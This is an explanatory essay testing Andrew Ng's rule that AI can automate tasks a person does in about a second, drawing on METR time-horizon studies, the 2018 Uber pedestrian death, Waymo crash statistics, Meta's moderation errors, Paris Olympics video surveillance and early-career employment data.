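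GPT-5's success varied widely even among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded at about a third on every run, failed at another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone deciding whether to give GPT-5 a two-hour task, knowing which of these groups the task belonged to would have been more useful than timing it more carefully.

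Horizons differ even more between kinds of task. In the test of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning, its horizon was about 15 seconds for KenKen and 2.6 hours for one test of spotting sabotage by an AI agent. The researchers' rough overall estimate of 15 to 40 minutes fits neither task. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial reasoning, which can be quick for people but hard for AI, as in Moravec's paradox.

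The result also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to the people who maintained it and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Like the lidar expert who answers instantly, a maintainer may finish a fix in ten minutes only because she has worked on the code for years.

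METR's results are difficult to apply directly to Ng's rule. METR timed professionals, but the "typical person" in Ng's rule might not know what a shell script is or be able to find one in three seconds. METR's seconds-long tasks test programming knowledge, whereas Ng was mostly thinking of seeing and hearing. Researchers also can't simply apply METR's times to other work. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that METR's approach needs a new study of people for each new set of tasks, and that attempts to avoid this rely on assumptions that become less reliable as the tasks become more varied and open-ended.

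### From test tasks to paid work

The tasks in METR's main collection are cleaner than most real work because each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness," which includes whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. In later work, METR found that agents scored much lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

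For the November 2026 update, METR added tasks that no program can grade. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its research, and METR staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar." A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

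In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Many of these projects take a person more than a day, far beyond Ng's one-second limit. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, against about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

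Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme example of a slow task. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with Claude, the company's AI. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Yet success on very hard problems doesn't guarantee success on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These faults would also spoil Ng's 50-page market report, even if the AI wrote it well.

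In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared test results with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on work that takes people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because those estimates were extrapolations and the companies' staff weren't doing METR's tasks. But one would expect a large gap if real work is messier than the tests and depends more on knowledge missing from the instructions. Even Google's nine minutes is 540 times as long as Ng's one second.

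## How deployed systems have done on Ng's own examples

Companies and governments have used AI for all three quick tasks in Ng's 2016 article: avoiding pedestrians, removing abusive posts and watching security video. It has done best at avoiding pedestrians, although the early results there were terrible.

### Cars and pedestrians

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

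The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going 44 mph. The software never labeled her a pedestrian. It first labeled her a vehicle and, 0.4 seconds later, an unknown object. It switched between those two labels several times, then changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, back to "unknown" at 1.5 seconds and to "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds.

The software used the labels to predict where she would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

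The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it with the braking Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

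An earlier correct judgment by the software could have saved the woman. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it needed about 42 meters to stop from that speed. It was covering that distance in roughly two seconds, so the software had about three and a half seconds after first detecting her to decide to brake.

A person watching the road could have made that decision with less than a second of thought, so the task was a false positive of Ng's rule for Uber's software in 2018. But better object recognition would have solved only part of the problem. The NTSB found that the software's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had also chosen to have the software discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to delay braking. After the crash, they changed it to keep that history and to brake as hard as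 allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision.

Robotaxis now do much better. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its rate was 93% lower. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

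The estimate of 93 depends on assumptions. Waymo starts from police records of human crashes, adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, and then allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that last adjustment, the expected number would fall to about 63, and Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower. Seven is also a small count, but even if luck had halved it, the gap would remain large.

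The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash record. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies had filed with the US government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

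IIHS did not publish a separate rate for pedestrians, so its study supports Waymo's general safety record but not the 93% figure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

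These statistics measure driving as a whole. A robotaxi may hit fewer pedestrians partly because it can't be distracted by a phone, and not because it recognizes people better than a driver does. But it couldn't hit so few if it often failed to recognize that it was about to hit someone. Ng was right about this example, at least for Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate.

A Waymo crash in Santa Monica shows how much a driver has to know before the one-second judgment begins. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during morning drop-off, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*. The Waymo car, going about 17 mph, braked sharply but still hit her, causing minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation and noted that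 other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Nobody could have seen the girl until she came out from behind the SUV. A cautious driver might have slowed to a crawl anyway, because children are likely to run into the road outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. Santa Monica Next wrote that the car had probably exceeded the 15 mph school-zone limit moments earlier. The incident illustrates Mitchell's point that people use a great deal of background knowledge when they glance at a street.

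Waymo's figures also don't measure the safety of other companies' cars. In October 2026, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Despite its name, that mode requires a human driver to supervise, as Uber's test car did.

### Hand signals

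In "AI for Everyone," Ng said that a self-driving car would struggle to understand a construction worker holding out a hand, a hitchhiker waving or a cyclist signaling a left turn. People gesture in so many ways that a company would find it hard to film enough of them, though it could easily collect 10,000 pictures of cars. The software would also have to be extremely accurate, because confusing "stop" with "go" could kill someone. Ng admitted that people, too, sometimes can't tell what someone waving at their car wants.

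Waymo was already working on the problem, and had said in 2016 that its cars could understand cyclists' hand signals. Salon (2019) described a video, released that February, in which a Waymo car stopped at a junction where the traffic lights had failed and then followed a police officer's signals. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) tells cyclists that Waymo's cars track their hand signals.

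But the cars still get confused. Futurism reported on a Waymo that froze in front of a construction worker who was waving it forward with one arm while holding a stop sign. Most drivers would have understood that the wave overruled the sign. Futurism also noted that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had recently found that Waymo's program for dealing with emergency services met industry standards, including for responding to traffic officers' hand signals.

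Police officers directing traffic and cyclists turning left use fairly standard gestures. A construction worker may improvise, and the meaning of a wave can depend on the sign in the worker's other hand, the cones on the road and what the car in front has just done. Waymo has had trouble with construction sites even without gestures. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall after several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

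Ng's counterexample is therefore partly out of date. AI can now read the common signals at least some of the time, but a demonstration video and advice to cyclists don't show how often it misreads them. When a robotaxi is unsure, it can stop and wait, which is safer than guessing but blocks the road.

### Abusive posts

Social media companies automated much of their moderation within a few years of Ng's article. Facebook's owner, Meta, publishes the share of removed posts that it found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, that share rose from about 24% in late 2017 to about 97% in late 2020. The figure leaves out posts that neither Meta's software nor its users caught, so it doesn't show how much of all hate speech Meta found.

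The figure also doesn't measure how many posts Meta removed by mistake. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two out of every ten removals may have been errors. Even at two million removals a day, a 10% error rate would mean 200,000 mistakes a day.

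Kaplan announced that Meta would focus its automatic scanning on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, rather than scan for every kind of violation. For less severe violations, the company would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. Meta later said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of Facebook views that were of bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

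Meta's retreat shows that a company can automate a quick task and later decide that the mistakes do too much harm. It doesn't show that the software had become worse at recognizing abuse, because Meta had also changed its rules and its view of how many wrongful removals were acceptable.

Some of those mistakes come from looking only at the post. Suppose a student writes "See you after school" under a classmate's photo. Anyone can read it in a second, and it is probably friendly. But if the student beat up the classmate last week, it is a threat. A moderator may need several minutes to read the two students' earlier messages and find out which it is.

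In Ng's terms, the input A doesn't contain enough information to determine the output B. The same four words should sometimes stay up and sometimes come down, so training on isolated comments can't teach software to tell the two cases apart. The software needs a larger A, which might include the earlier conversation, the relationship between the two people and the slang they use. A human moderator who gives each post one second has the same problem.

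Automation can also spread a single human mistake. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, reported that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images. Meta's software then automatically removed matching copies. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. The software had correctly done the quick task of matching images, but the original decision to ban the cartoon was wrong.

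LLMs can help with some of this because they can take in the conversation and a written policy as well as the post. Kaplan said Meta had started using them for a second opinion on some content before taking action. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that checks posts against a moderation policy supplied by the user, so a company can change the policy without collecting new training examples. However, OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard was slower and more expensive to run. A company with billions of posts to check may therefore use a conventional classifier first and save the LLM for doubtful cases.

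### Security video

If a security guard's work is a series of one-second judgments, as Ng suggested, the number of judgments creates a problem even if AI makes each one very well:

false alarms per day = judgments per day × false-alarm rate

Software that judges a camera's video once per second makes 86,400 judgments a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm 0.1% of the time, one camera will produce about 86 false alarms a day, and a building with 100 cameras will produce about 8,640. If each camera also catches one real incident a day, which would be a lot for most buildings, only about one alarm in 87 will be real. To limit false alarms to one per camera per day, the software would need to be wrong on only about 0.001% of its judgments.

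The calculation treats every second as a separate chance to make a mistake. In practice, if a coat on a chair looks like a person, it will look like one for hours, and the software can combine the repeated alarms into one. The company can also raise the confidence threshold for an alarm, but the software will then miss more real incidents. Uber's engineers faced the same choice when they added the one-second pause before braking.

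France tested this kind of software in public around the Paris 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law allowed the authorities to use it to detect eight types of event, including abandoned objects, people in forbidden areas, dense crowds and people who had fallen. The law excluded facial recognition. An official evaluation committee led by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux reported in January 2025 that performance varied greatly with the type of event and the place. The software was fairly good at detecting people entering a forbidden area. It was much less reliable with abandoned objects, where 62% of about 270 alerts were false alarms and staff considered only 21 relevant.

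These results fit the rule only partly. A person can see at once that somebody has crossed a barrier, and the software could usually detect that too. Recognizing a bag also takes less than a second, but deciding that its owner has abandoned it takes longer, because the owner may be buying a coffee ten feet away. As with the comment under the photo, the answer depends on something outside the image.

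On October 20, 2025, a gun detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, falsely flagged a student who was holding an empty bag of Doritos. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and canceled it. The principal didn't realize this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for backup. Armed police arrived, ordered the student to the ground and handcuffed him before they found the bag.

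Most people would need only a second to tell a snack bag from a gun in a clear picture, so the software's mistake counts against the rule. But people checking the alarm had corrected the mistake before the police arrived. The district had automated a quick judgment without making sure that everyone who received an alarm would also learn if it was cancelled. Ng had told executives to work out this kind of connection between an automated task and the larger process.

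### From tasks to jobs

A guard also has to respond to what the cameras show, so automating the watching could leave much of the job in place. It could even add work if somebody has to check dozens of false alarms.

Ng had once been quicker to conclude that automating tasks would eliminate jobs. In June 2017 he told a conference audience that a medical student who chose radiology would have "a perfectly fine 5 year career." By 2025, hospitals wanted more radiologists than ever. Deena Mousa reported in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025) that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology that year. Mousa also cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

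By 2026 Ng was putting more weight on the tasks AI can't do. He estimated that AI could do perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks in many jobs and argued that this makes the other 60 to 70% more valuable. Suppose AI does the work that used to fill 40% of an employee's hours, at almost no cost. She can then get about 67% more done in the same time. Her judgment is now the scarce part of the work, so an employer may be willing to pay more for it.

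Whether the employer still needs as many people depends on how much demand grows. If customers want twice as much once the work becomes cheaper, the company will hire. If they want only 20% more, it can manage with about 28% fewer employees, each of them more productive. Ng's estimate can't be used to predict which will happen, because it covers what AI can do within a job but not how much customers will buy.

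Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found evidence for a less hopeful view in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025). They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track employment by occupation after ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate work rather than to help them do it.

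The study can't prove that AI caused the decline, but the economists compared workers within the same companies, so a general slump at technology firms doesn't easily explain it. They suggested that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books more easily than knowledge they pick up through experience. If so, an average of 30 to 40% may be misleading, because AI may be able to do only a small part of a senior programmer's work but almost all of a new graduate's.
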